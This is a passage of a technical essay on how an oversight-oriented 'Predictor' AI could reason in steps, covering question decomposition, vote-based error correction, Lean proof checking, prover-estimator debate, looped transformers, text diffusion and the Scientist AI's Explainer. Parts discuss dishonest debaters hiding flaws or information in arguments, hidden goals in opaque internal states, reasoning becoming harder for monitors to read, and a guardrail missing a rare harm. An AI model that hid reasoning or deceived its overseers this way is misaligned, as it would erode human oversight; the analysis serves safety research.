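By 2023, language models could split questions into parts themselves. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model from the time of Claude 1.3 write subquestions, answer each in a separate context and use the results to answer the original question. It got 81.8% of 1,200 multiple-choice questions right, compared with 86.0% for an ordinary chain of thought and 79.7% for an immediate answer. Using separate contexts therefore kept a third of the gain from written reasoning, though these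 scores are now only of historical interest.

The effect of separating the contexts may have lasted better. When the prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a chain of thought but by only 3.6 points with separate contexts, presumably because most subquestions didn't repeat the cue. Separation also made the final answer depend more on the steps. Inserting a mistake into the steps changed the answer about 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues count this as an advantage because it suggests that the written steps are the model's real reasons, but it also means that a wrong step is more likely to change the answer.

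### How errors add up

If each step is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the chance of getting s steps right is pˢ. At 99% per step, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time and 1,000 almost never. Asking three times and taking the majority answer helps a great deal. Two or three of the answers are right with probability

$$0.99^3 + 3 \times 0.99^2 \times 0.01 = 0.9997,$$

which raises the chance of getting through 1,000 steps to about 74%.

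A better rule keeps asking until one answer leads every other by k votes. If all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the chance that the right answer wins is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If each vote on a step is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 96 million steps. Most steps finish after four votes, and the average is about 4.1.

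| Steps, each 99% reliable | One answer per step | Majority of three | Lead of four votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,048,575 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 99% |

### A million moves without a mistake

The last row gives the length of a solution that a language model found to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In 2025, leading reasoning models that wrote out whole solutions began to fail at around six disks, which takes 63 moves.

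Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, handled each move with fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in long reasoning. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. Each call returned a move and the resulting position. Once one reply led by three votes, the scaffold passed that move and position to the next calls and discarded the rest of the text.

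The scaffold also threw out any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Long replies usually meant that the model had become confused. About 10% of them were wrong, compared with roughly 1 in 1,000 shorter ones. With this filter and the voting, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

This took at least 3.1 million calls. The shortest reply in the first round of voting was 256 tokens, so the run probably produced more than 800 million tokens. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the same puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, but they were testing whether a model can follow instructions for a very long time. They estimated costs beforehand and found that the small model would save thousands of dollars over the other commercial models they considered, including one with a lower error rate.

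The computation needed per move grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, because a slightly larger lead in the vote is enough to protect a much longer run. But the task must be split finely. If each move is 99% reliable, two attempts at 1,000 moves almost never match, so a vote between them would hardly ever finish. By the paper's formula, having one call make all 1,000 moves would take roughly 20,000 times as much computation as giving each move its own call.

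In every call, GPT-4.1 mini reasoned in text for a few hundred tokens before giving its move, so the experiment replaced one very long chain of thought with millions of short ones. It doesn't show that a chain of single passes can achieve the same result. Both bans would forbid the short chains, though a network trained on this puzzle could presumably learn to make each move in one pass.

### When the errors agree

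Voting removes errors only if they differ from one call to the next. Suppose 1 step in 1,000 contains something that always misleads the network. A run of 1,000 steps then avoids all such steps only 37% of the time, and adding votes doesn't raise that figure.

In early tests of the Hanoi system, the model ran twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps and never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain. The filter removed some of these shared errors, especially by rejecting badly formatted replies. One remaining step took 18 rounds of voting. The model kept reading a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk when disk 2 was. It then wrote the resulting position in different ways, which split the wrong votes between two answers.

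Voting has a more basic problem when the model is a Predictor. The Hanoi votes differed because a sampling routine drew different text in each call, but a single pass that returns a probability gives the same number every time, so asking the identical question three times adds nothing. The scaffold would have to reword the question or consult separately trained networks. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording to make errors less alike, but networks that learned from the same data may well make the same errors whatever the wording.

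### Letting Lean reject the bad steps

A proof checker removes the need for a vote. In Lean, a prover proposes a step, and the software either rejects it or works out what remains to prove. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AlphaProof. According to Google DeepMind (2024), which developed AlphaProof, it combines a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. Together with the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2, AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AI provers have since gone much further, as the Navier–Stokes proof shows.

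With a checker, the system can succeed even when most proposals are wrong. If only 1 proposal in 10 is right, a vote would probably choose a wrong step, but 50 independent attempts will include at least one right proposal 99.5% of the time, and the checker can pick it out. Failed attempts only waste computation.

Lean applies the same rules to every step, however the prover arrived at it, so a developer can let the prover write long chains of thought, learn from rewards and pursue the goal of finishing the proof. A scaffold can then put the proved statement into the Predictor's context as a fact, as it could with a calculator's result.

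Even in mathematics, automatic checking has two weaknesses. Lean could contain a bug that an extensive search finds. More commonly, somebody may mistranslate the question, so that Lean accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. A missing condition can make a famous conjecture trivially true, and a system that tries millions of proofs is quite likely to find that trivial proof.

Empirical science has no equivalent of Lean, because its answers can't be derived from agreed axioms. Lean could verify that a dose calculation for the lung drug follows from assumptions about how fast the body clears the drug, but not that those assumptions are true of patients. Other tools can take over particular steps. For example, ordinary code can carry out the 6,000 updates in a simulation of a spacecraft's ascent, so the network wouldn't have to do the longest serial calculation. But the simulation's accuracy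 is limited by its equations, and choosing them is part of the scientific question.

Experiments can check a scientific step, but they are slow and sometimes give wrong results, which heavy search tends to exploit. Suppose a test approves every correct hypothesis and 10% of wrong ones. If 1 proposal in 10 is correct, only about 53% of the approved hypotheses will be correct. If 1 in 100 is correct, the share drops to about 9%. With a checker that never approves a wrong hypothesis, the share stays at 100% however rare correct proposals are.

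### Who knows how to split the question?

Directing the steps from outside is difficult mainly because somebody has to know what the steps are. The Hanoi prompts supplied a complete strategy, so the model only had to apply it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this execution from insight, or coming up with the strategy, and leave insight largely to future work.

An early experiment had a language model choose the steps for multiplication problems. Several calls to GPT-4.1 mini each proposed a way to break a product into two simpler problems, other calls voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this on the smaller problems. With enough votes, it correctly answered every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication is an easy subject for this because schoolbooks contain many good ways to split it.

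There may be no known way to split a research question into steps. Even when factoring 8,633, a person has to notice that it is close to 93² to find the much shorter route through 93² − 4². Mathematicians and scientists often find the useful intermediate question after an earlier attempt has failed, so they can't write down all the steps in advance.

A person could choose each question after reading the last answer, but at one minute per question, 10,000 steps would take 167 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. OpenAI's staff directed the Navier–Stokes agents much more loosely and let them choose the steps. LawZero has a learned component, the Explainer, propose the steps.

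### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A bad split can be worse than none, because it can make a false conclusion look well supported. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in tests of debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. The tests used people arguing about physics problems, and a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments and expect it to limit amplification as well.

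Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Quick tests show it is composite but don't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges that look equally likely, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which one, and a judge who checks a range at random will find nothing wrong 999 times in 1,000.

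A scaffold that queries a Predictor about each range separately has the same problem. The correct probability that any given range is empty is 0.999. If the scaffold treats the ranges as independent, it multiplies these probabilities and gives the number a 37% chance of being prime, when the Predictor could have output 0 directly. The chain rule avoids this mistake if the Predictor accounts for the number being composite in each fresh context. Conditioned on the first 999 ranges being empty, it will assign probability 0 to the last one being empty, so the product will be 0.

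The physics debates were less artificial, and Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell the obfuscated arguments from honest ones, because an honest argument can also be long and fail if any one step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano also point out that an expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check. Much of what the expert knows comes from having seen many cases. A network's knowledge may be similar, so splitting its answer into small readable steps could lose some of that knowledge.

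*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the best theoretical reply so far. In its protocol, a prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and is rewarded for correctly betting whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover splits that subclaim next, and after a fixed number of rounds a person judges the one that remains.

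In the factoring example, the estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because it can report that one range contains a factor and that all the ranges are equally likely. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is can't gain by betting against those probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that the prover can't beat on average and that uses only moderately more computation. Their bound on that computation includes a multiplier that grows eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so a prover would have to introduce the 1,000 ranges in stages, a few at a time.

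An honest prover is sure of winning only if the argument is stable. Suppose the probability that each subclaim is wrong is at most ε. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if the probability that the conclusion changes is then at most ρε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. A 100-line proof that fails if any line fails has a ρ of 100.

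The number of training debates needed before the rewards become informative grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Five rounds would take on the order of 1,000 debates with a ρ of 4 and 10 billion with a ρ of 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that future protocols might use Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This is a sensible division, and debate would cover some of the empirical questions that Lean can't.

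The protocol makes splitting safer more than it makes hard questions answerable. It rejects a true argument if the only available split is unstable, because it can't tell such an argument from a false one. Its guarantees also hold on average and not for every question, and the paper includes no experiments with language models. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, which used a different definition of stability.)

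Training a Predictor as the estimator might also conflict with consequence-invariance. The estimator's reward depends on how the prover responds to its answers, which looks much like the feedback from interactions that Bengio and colleagues want to keep out of the Predictor's training. A developer could avoid the conflict by training the Predictor on fixed data and then using it as the estimator without further rewards.

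### When one answer enters the next question

Having people or automatic checkers direct the steps avoids self-conditioning completely when the parts of a problem don't depend on one another. For example, the transit planner's questions about cost and risk can go to separate copies of the network, and neither copy has to read the other's answer.

Questions are harder to split up when their parts depend on each other. Suppose the Predictor gives a 0.6 chance that a drug reaches the lungs, a 0.5 chance that it works if it does, and no chance that it works otherwise. The scaffold can ask about both cases and combine them, which gives the correct 0.30. If it instead takes the likelier answer and tells the next copy that the drug reaches the lungs, the result is 0.5. Voting would hide this mistake rather than fix it, because voting removes real uncertainty along with the random errors it is meant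 to remove. If the scaffold samples yes-or-no answers, each with a 0.6 chance of "yes", until one answer leads by ten votes, "yes" wins 98% of the time, although the Predictor's probability is still 0.6.

Asking about every case is practical only when there are few cases. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and a program can keep a probability for each while it works through the instructions. Twenty disks on three pegs have about 3.5 billion legal positions, so the Hanoi scaffold had to settle on a single position after each move. Under the narrower ban, settling on one position counts as self-conditioning, and so does copying subanswers into later questions, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did.

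Passing only the position and the last move between calls is a much milder form of step-by-step reasoning than an ordinary chain of thought. In Hanoi, these carry about 34 bits of information, whereas even the shortest reply in the first round could have carried more than 4,000. Discarding the rest of the text removes the reply's style, confidence and apparent author, so a character like the salesman has almost no way to carry over from one call to the next. Meyerson and colleagues similarly argue that narrow tasks and limited views make models easier to audit and give them fewer chances to collude.

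However, a wrong position would still mislead every later call. The Hanoi system could pass on its guesses because each step had one right answer, which the model nearly always found. Few intermediate claims about a lung disease can be settled that reliably. When a checker can't confirm such a claim, the scaffold has to carry its probability forward or accept some self-conditioning.

The questions can also carry information. If a model writes the next subquestion after reading earlier answers, its wording may suggest a conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that debaters could hide information in their subclaims. A developer can restrict the messages to a fixed format, like the list of disks on each peg. This works well when people know in advance which facts each step will need, so it suits puzzles and routine procedures much better than open research.

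## Can a predictor compute for longer without reading its own samples?

When nobody knows the steps of a problem in advance, a developer can give the network more time to find them. Several designs do this by carrying internal numbers from one pass to the next, instead of sampled words as in a chain of thought. The strict ban excludes all of these designs because each runs layers more than once. The narrower ban excludes only those that read back a sample, which are text diffusion and some versions of the others.

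### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces an output, with the same weights each time. Write x for the question as the first few layers have processed it, h_t for the internal numbers after t loops, and f for the repeated layers. Each loop computes

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x),$$

and after the last one, a few closing layers turn h into a probability. No step has to sample a word.

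Suppose the five cups start in the order ABCDE and the instructions are "swap, ?, swap, move". A smudge hides the second instruction, which is 70% likely to be "move" and 30% likely to be "swap". A network could apply one instruction per loop and store a probability for each order that is still possible.

| Loops completed | Instruction just applied | Orders stored in h, with their weights |
|---|---|---|
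| 0 | None | ABCDE 1 |
| 1 | Swap | BACDE 1 |
| 2 | Smudged | EBACD 0.7, ABCDE 0.3 |
| 3 | Swap | BEACD 0.7, BACDE 0.3 |
| 4 | Move | DBEAC 0.7, EBACD 0.3 |

The statement "cup D ends up first" then gets the correct probability, 0.7. If a model working in text guessed that the smudged word was "move" and wrote down the resulting order, later steps would treat the guess as certain and the answer would be 1. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so a few thousand internal numbers can easily hold a weight for each. A trained network may organise the work differently or get the weights wrong, but unlike a written word, a hidden state doesn't force it to settle on one guess.

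Working models differ mainly in which layers they repeat. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice, according to Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times. Huginn, a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats only the middle four of its eight layers. It feeds the processed question back in on every loop, as in the formula. Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number later.

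A developer can also convert an existing model into a looped one. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes converting OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, by dividing it into the same three parts as Huginn and training it further. Nanbeige's developers got better results by training a looped model from scratch.

### How much do extra loops help?

The benefit depends on the task. Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short text, mostly levelled off after about eight loops, but its scores in grade-school mathematics and programming kept improving with more loops. Raschka also describes experiments in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information a network could memorise. A looped Predictor would presumably get better at working things out, but it would still need as many parameters as any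 other network to store the same facts.

*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that Ouro-2.6B, with four loops and further reinforcement learning, scored 26.7% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 3.3% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with more parameters. On a 30-problem test, those scores would mean eight correct answers and one. Ouro used 2.63 times as much computation per token, and the two models were trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning. Ouro also wrote out its reasoning, so the result doesn't show how well loops can replace written reasoning.

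Looping a whole model N times takes about N times as much computation, in both training and use, so it should be compared with an ordinary model that gets the same computation. By this standard, *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that Ouro-2.6B should compete with a model of about 10 billion parameters, and Huginn, with 32 loops, with one of 112 billion. The second figure seems too high, because Huginn repeats only half of its layers. With 32 loops it runs 132 layers instead of 8, about 16 times as many. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites a report that training a recurrent model can take as much computation as training an ordinary one ten times its size. It also describes such models as hard to optimise and liable to run out of memory when they loop many times.

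Two studies from 2026 made fairer comparisons at larger scale, using mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. *SMELT* (2026) compares looped and ordinary models of up to 54 billion parameters, with nearly equal computation per token, total parameters and memory for earlier tokens. Running the middle half of the layers twice reduced the training computation needed to reach a given loss by 6.8–18.0%. This saving is useful but small compared with the gains from written steps in mathematics.

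Using more than two loops did not help at a fixed compute budget. In a test on smaller models, the loss was 1.9445 with no looping, 1.9257 with two loops, 1.9385 with three and 1.9360 with four. Each additional loop required more computation, so the researchers had to make the network narrower to stay within the budget. They also discuss an earlier scaling law by Schwethelm and colleagues, in which running a block r times is equivalent to having about r^0.46 separate blocks. Under this law, two runs are equivalent to 1.4 blocks, four to 1.9, and 32 to only 4.9.

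Gao and colleagues also settled on two loops. Their largest model, Loopie-20B, overtook an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model about three-quarters of the way through an 800-billion-token training run. But they matched the two models by training time, and Loopie did roughly 42% more computation in its layers. This was possible because storing fewer layers freed memory and let the hardware work more efficiently. So part of the advantage comes from engineering that has little to do with reasoning.

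The best number of loops for efficient training may not be the best for a Predictor that gets one hard question at a time. Gao and colleagues accept that more loops may be useful where computation at answering time is cheap. But a developer can't count on adding loops after training to improve answers. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the gains as unreliable, with Ouro as a particularly clear case.

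The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a more optimistic estimate. It cites experiments on open models suggesting that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without written reasoning, where a task's length is the time it takes people. If this held generally, doubling the layers would let a model do tasks about six times as long. The post's author isn't very confident in the figure, and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

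### Sending the last layer's output back to the first

Hao and colleagues proposed the continuous chain of thought in 2024 under the name COCONUT. The network uses its final hidden state directly as the next input, whereas in an ordinary chain of thought it would sample a word. Each step adds a position that later steps can attend to, so the chain can store intermediate results as well as extend the computation.

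Each step can also pass much more information to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 2,000 16-bit numbers can hold 32,000. A network might use the extra room to represent several possibilities at once, such as the two orders of the cups.

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) combines the two channels by giving the network both the sampled token and the hidden state that produced it. The narrower ban would exclude writing text this way, because the network reads its own samples. But the network can also read the question several times without writing anything, which a Predictor could do under the narrower ban. On the second reading, each position receives the final hidden state that the first reading produced for the position before it.

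With two or three readings, Wang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model matched ordinary models trained on twice as much text, in loss and on multiple-choice questions. Further readings changed almost nothing because the hidden state had already settled. The researchers don't know why it settles after three readings.

Training for repeated reading took fairly little extra compute. In one run, 75% of the training batches used a single reading, 22% used two and 3% used three, which required 28% more passes than usual. Without the triple readings, the hidden state became unstable when the network read more times than it had in training. Including them kept it stable over 1,000 readings. This stability isn't evidence of longer reasoning, because the network makes no further progress once its hidden state stops changing.

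*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes another variant, which adds "latent thought tokens". These are extra positions where the network computes and passes on its hidden state.

### Revising a draft

Some designs start with a complete draft of the answer and improve it, as small recursive networks do for puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. In each round, the network takes in the puzzle, its current draft and its hidden state, then updates the draft and the hidden state. An early guess in one corner of a Sudoku grid can change once the rest of the grid rules it out. According to *Solve the Loop*, this kind of repetition has helped with hard reasoning tasks where little training data exists. But a Sudoku has fixed rules and one correct solution, so success there is weak evidence that the method would help with a question about a lung disease.

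Energy-based refinement makes the improvement explicit. The network learns a score E(x, y), called the energy, which is low when a candidate answer y fits the question x. The system then adjusts the candidate in the direction that lowers the energy:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial E(x, y_t)}{\partial y}.$$

For example, if E is (y − 0.7)² and the step size η is 0.25, a first guess of 0.5 moves to 0.6, then 0.65, then 0.675. Each step passes only the revised guess to the next. The basic method samples nothing, although some versions add random noise.

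A Predictor has little need for this refinement when y is a single probability, because it could score all 101 whole-number percentages from 0% to 100% in parallel. Refinement would be more useful when y is something large, such as a candidate explanation of a patient's symptoms. It is also a built-in form of the search that Hubinger and colleagues worry networks might learn. Here the developer at least chooses the search's objective and can train the energy to measure fit to a fixed dataset, although the network that computes the energy is as hard to interpret as any other.

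Text diffusion revises a whole passage at once. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such model, Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, which starts with a canvas of randomly chosen tokens. At each step, it runs its network over the entire canvas, samples a new token for each position, keeps those predicted with fairly high confidence and replaces the others with random tokens. It can take up to 48 steps, though 12 to 16 are usually enough.

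Between steps, DiffusionGemma passes on both the sampled tokens and, for each position, an average of the possible tokens' internal representations, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gives "no" 60% and "yes" 40%, the average retains some of both, whereas sampling keeps only one. The narrower ban would exclude DiffusionGemma because it passes on sampled tokens. A version that passed on only the averages would comply, but it would be a different model and might perform worse.

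### Longer stretches that nobody can read

Loops and continuous thoughts remove the sampled text that could turn into a character, but they lengthen the computation between points that people can read. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, repeating a whole network k times multiplies its opaque serial depth by k. The 100-layer model with a depth of 9,300 would therefore reach 18,600 with two loops and almost 300,000 with 32.

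Engels and colleagues calculated an upper bound on DiffusionGemma's depth, which depends on whether people can read what passes between its steps. If they can't, the bound is 608,016 levels, 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can read every intermediate state, the bound drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher figure assumes that DiffusionGemma runs all 48 steps. It would be about a third as large in normal use, which takes fewer steps.

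To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues restricted the averages to a few tokens per position. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability of at least 3%, didn't reduce performance in mathematics, science or programming. The more likely tokens were mostly guesses at the final word or at words nearby. Automatic monitors got about as much useful information from DiffusionGemma's text as from Gemma 4's.

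This is fairly good evidence that DiffusionGemma isn't doing much hidden reasoning between steps, but weaker evidence that people can follow its reasoning. Every token can change at every step, and later parts of the text can influence earlier ones, so the order of the sentences need not match the order in which the model worked things out. Engels and colleagues also warn that the result depends on how this model averages its tokens, and a different design or a lot of reinforcement learning could make the states much harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues still count the model as having high unreadable depth because they doubt that interpreting internal states will work as well in larger models.

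| Method | What passes to the next step | Does the network read its own samples? | Unreadable depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated layers | Hidden state, sometimes with the processed question | No | Grows with the number of loops |
| Small recursive networks | Draft answer and hidden state | No | Grows with the number of rounds |
| Continuous chain of thought | Final hidden state | No | One full pass per step |
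| Full-bandwidth transformer | Final hidden state, plus a token if it is writing | Only if it is writing | Grows with the number of readings or written tokens |
| Energy-based refinement | Revised candidate | No | Grows with the number of revisions |
| DiffusionGemma | Sampled tokens and weighted averages | Yes | 1.1 or 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 |

A 32-layer network looped twice has the same depth as a 64-layer network run once, which is one argument against treating loops as a special danger. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* accepts this for equal depths, but points out that a looped model might be trained with few loops and then run with more, with little or no further training. An ordinary network can't be made deeper this way. A limit on depth would therefore have to cover the highest number of loops the system can run, not just the number it usually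 runs.

It is also unclear where a safe limit would be. According to the post, experts in circuit complexity consulted by the researcher Geoffrey Irving think a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much. If they are right, adding two or four loops to a hundred layers would be hard to justify by depth alone, but the hundred layers might also be hard to justify that way.

### Could a hidden state carry a goal?

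Looping does remove one way a character can take over. In the supplement example, each sampled sentence moved the salesman's weight away from 0.10. A loop produces no samples that the network could treat as evidence, so a well-trained network can keep the weight at 0.10 throughout and give the right answer, 0.275. If the loop also starts from a fixed state, every run on the same question gives the same result, so chance can't make some runs settle on the salesman. But if a question's wording leads the loop to a wrong answer, it will do so on every run.

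A hidden state can carry a plan, as it did in the main Sokoban network. But reinforcement learning had trained that network to solve levels, so it had a goal to plan for. This doesn't show that a network trained only to fit a fixed dataset would form plans of its own, but if it did, it wouldn't need text to store them.

Extra depth also weakens one reason to trust a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve a standard planning problem in which an agent chooses actions whose results are partly random. Each added loop increases the depth, so this limit rules out less planning.

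A stateless Predictor would lose a goal held only in its hidden state when the query ended, but a goal built into its weights could return in every query, whether or not it uses loops.

The goal might also look different from the salesman's. Training shapes a loop's hidden states mainly by how useful they are to later steps, so they need not correspond to anything a person would write, unlike sampled words. This may make a humanlike character less likely, but it would also make an unfamiliar goal harder to recognise. None of these studies of looped and continuous-thought models tests for such a goal.

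The closest evidence from a leading model is ambiguous. The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers, and OpenAI found its reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Raschka thinks looping is probably not the cause, since the decline mostly coincided with shorter and less informative reasoning, which more capable models tend to produce anyway. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and attributes the trend to causes other than architecture. Sheffield and colleagues reply that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, and consider added depth a plausible contributor. Even if added depth did contribute, Astra's behaviour is a poor guide to a looped Predictor trained on fixed data, because Astra was trained to carry out tasks.

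A developer of a looped Predictor could at least see how its answer changes by applying the closing layers after every loop. Ouro uses a similar mechanism to choose which loop supplies the output. For "8,633 is prime", the probabilities might go from 0.41 to 0.20 to 0.02. A sudden change in a late loop, on a question that should need little computation, would be a reason to investigate, though the developer couldn't tell the cause from the probabilities alone.

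## How does the Scientist AI design reason in steps, and does the risk return with it?

The Scientist AI gets its extra computation by generating readable statements between passes, without looping any layers. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, when the Predictor doesn't answer a question directly, a trained generative model called the Explainer first proposes a few latent statements. These are statements that bear on the question but whose truth nobody has observed. The Predictor gives each one a probability, and a sampling routine marks it "true" with that probability and "false" otherwise. The Predictor then answers the original question with those truth values in its context. The system repeats this many times and averages the answers.

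Write z for one combination of truth values. The average approximates the sum

$$Q_{\text{avg}}(y \mid x) = \sum_z Q(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z).$$

When the question is whether 8,633 is prime, the Explainer might propose the statement "89 × 97 = 8,633". Finding the factor 89 is the hard part, and the Explainer has already done it. The Predictor only has to check one multiplication, which a shallow network can do, and might give the statement a probability of 0.99. If the statement is true, the probability that 8,633 is prime is 0. If it is false, the Predictor might fall back on its direct answer of 0.41. The overall probability that 8,633 is prime is then 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.41, or about 0.004, which is much closer to the correct answer of 0 than the direct answer is.

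Twenty statements have over a million combinations of truth values, so the system usually has to sample. With 10 statements, each sample takes 11 passes, one per statement and one for the question. A hundred samples take 1,100 passes, but at most 11 of them have to run one after another. The Explainer can propose how the statements depend on each other, so the Predictor can judge independent ones in parallel.

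Sampling works badly when an unlikely statement matters a lot. Suppose a script has a 2% chance of containing a hidden deletion routine, a 60% chance of doing harm if it does, and no chance of doing harm otherwise. The probability of harm is 0.012, so a guardrail with a 1% limit should block it. But about 40% of the time, no more than one of 100 samples will include the routine, and the average estimate of harm will be 0.006 or less, which is below the limit. When there are only a few statements, ordinary code can avoid this by summing over all of them instead of sampling.

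### Proof sketches and salesmen

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a proof sketch for a conjecture. Suppose the Predictor's direct answer is 0.6, and the Explainer proposes three lemmas that together imply the conjecture. The Predictor gives the first lemma 0.98, the second 0.95 if the first holds, and the third 0.97 if both hold, so the chance that all three hold is about 0.90. It gives the conjecture 0.99 if they all hold and 0.5 if any fails, since a conjecture can be true even if one proof of it fails. The conjecture's overall probability is therefore 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.5, or about 0.94. The system can return the lemmas with the answer, and a mathematician who also sees their probabilities will know that the second lemma needs the most attention.

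During training, the Explainer also proposes possible explanations for the data. If the data record that somebody wrote "this supplement works", the Explainer has to include the possibility that the supplement works, and it might add that the author sells supplements. The data may never show whether either statement is true, but both affect how likely the author was to write the sentence, so training can adjust the Predictor's probabilities for them. Bengio and colleagues rely on this to teach the Predictor to judge claims for which it has no labelled examples.

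### Learning to sample explanations

The 2026 paper defines the Explainer by its function and leaves its training method open, but compares it to earlier work that Bengio co-wrote. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treat a chain of thought as a latent variable Z that links a question X to an answer Y. The chains worth sampling are the ones that probably led from X to Y, and their distribution is

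$$p(Z \mid X, Y) \propto p(XZY).$$

A language model can easily score a finished chain in this way, but it is much harder to write chains one token at a time so that each appears as often as its score warrants. Hu and colleagues train the model to do this with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a kind of reinforcement learning that makes the probability of sampling something proportional to its reward. If three chains have scores of 6, 3 and 1, the trained model should write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Training that only maximises reward would tend to settle on the first chain, which would make averaging over explanations of little use.

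They tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using sums and differences of several numbers. The model could use a calculator that handled only two numbers at once, so it had to plan the steps. Training used 50 worked examples and 1,000 questions with answers. None of them had more than four numbers.

| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
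| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| Copying worked examples | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reward-maximising reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |

The reward-maximising model wrote chains that scored highly but didn't use the calculator correctly. In another test, a model trained on only ten labelled examples had to decide whether sentences from film reviews were subjective. Sampling ten explanations and taking a majority vote gave 71.4% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for ordinary training on the labels. With 50 examples, ordinary training was slightly better.

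These are small experiments on an old model, but they are good evidence that a network can learn to sample useful explanations. They provide less evidence about calibration. Hu and colleagues note that their method improves inference but doesn't change the model's knowledge, so it doesn't fix miscalibration or invented facts.

The Scientist AI also weights explanations differently. In the work of Hu and colleagues, an explanation gets more weight the more often the sampler produces it. In the Scientist AI, the Explainer only chooses the statements, and the Predictor assigns each one a probability. This reduces the Explainer's influence, but how much depends on whether the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another.

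### When the two routes disagree

Suppose the Predictor's direct answer to whether a drug treats a lung disease is 0.30. The Explainer then proposes the statement that the drug reduces inflammation. The Predictor gives this 0.8, and gives the drug a 0.9 chance of working if the statement is true and 0.1 if it is false. The averaged answer is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

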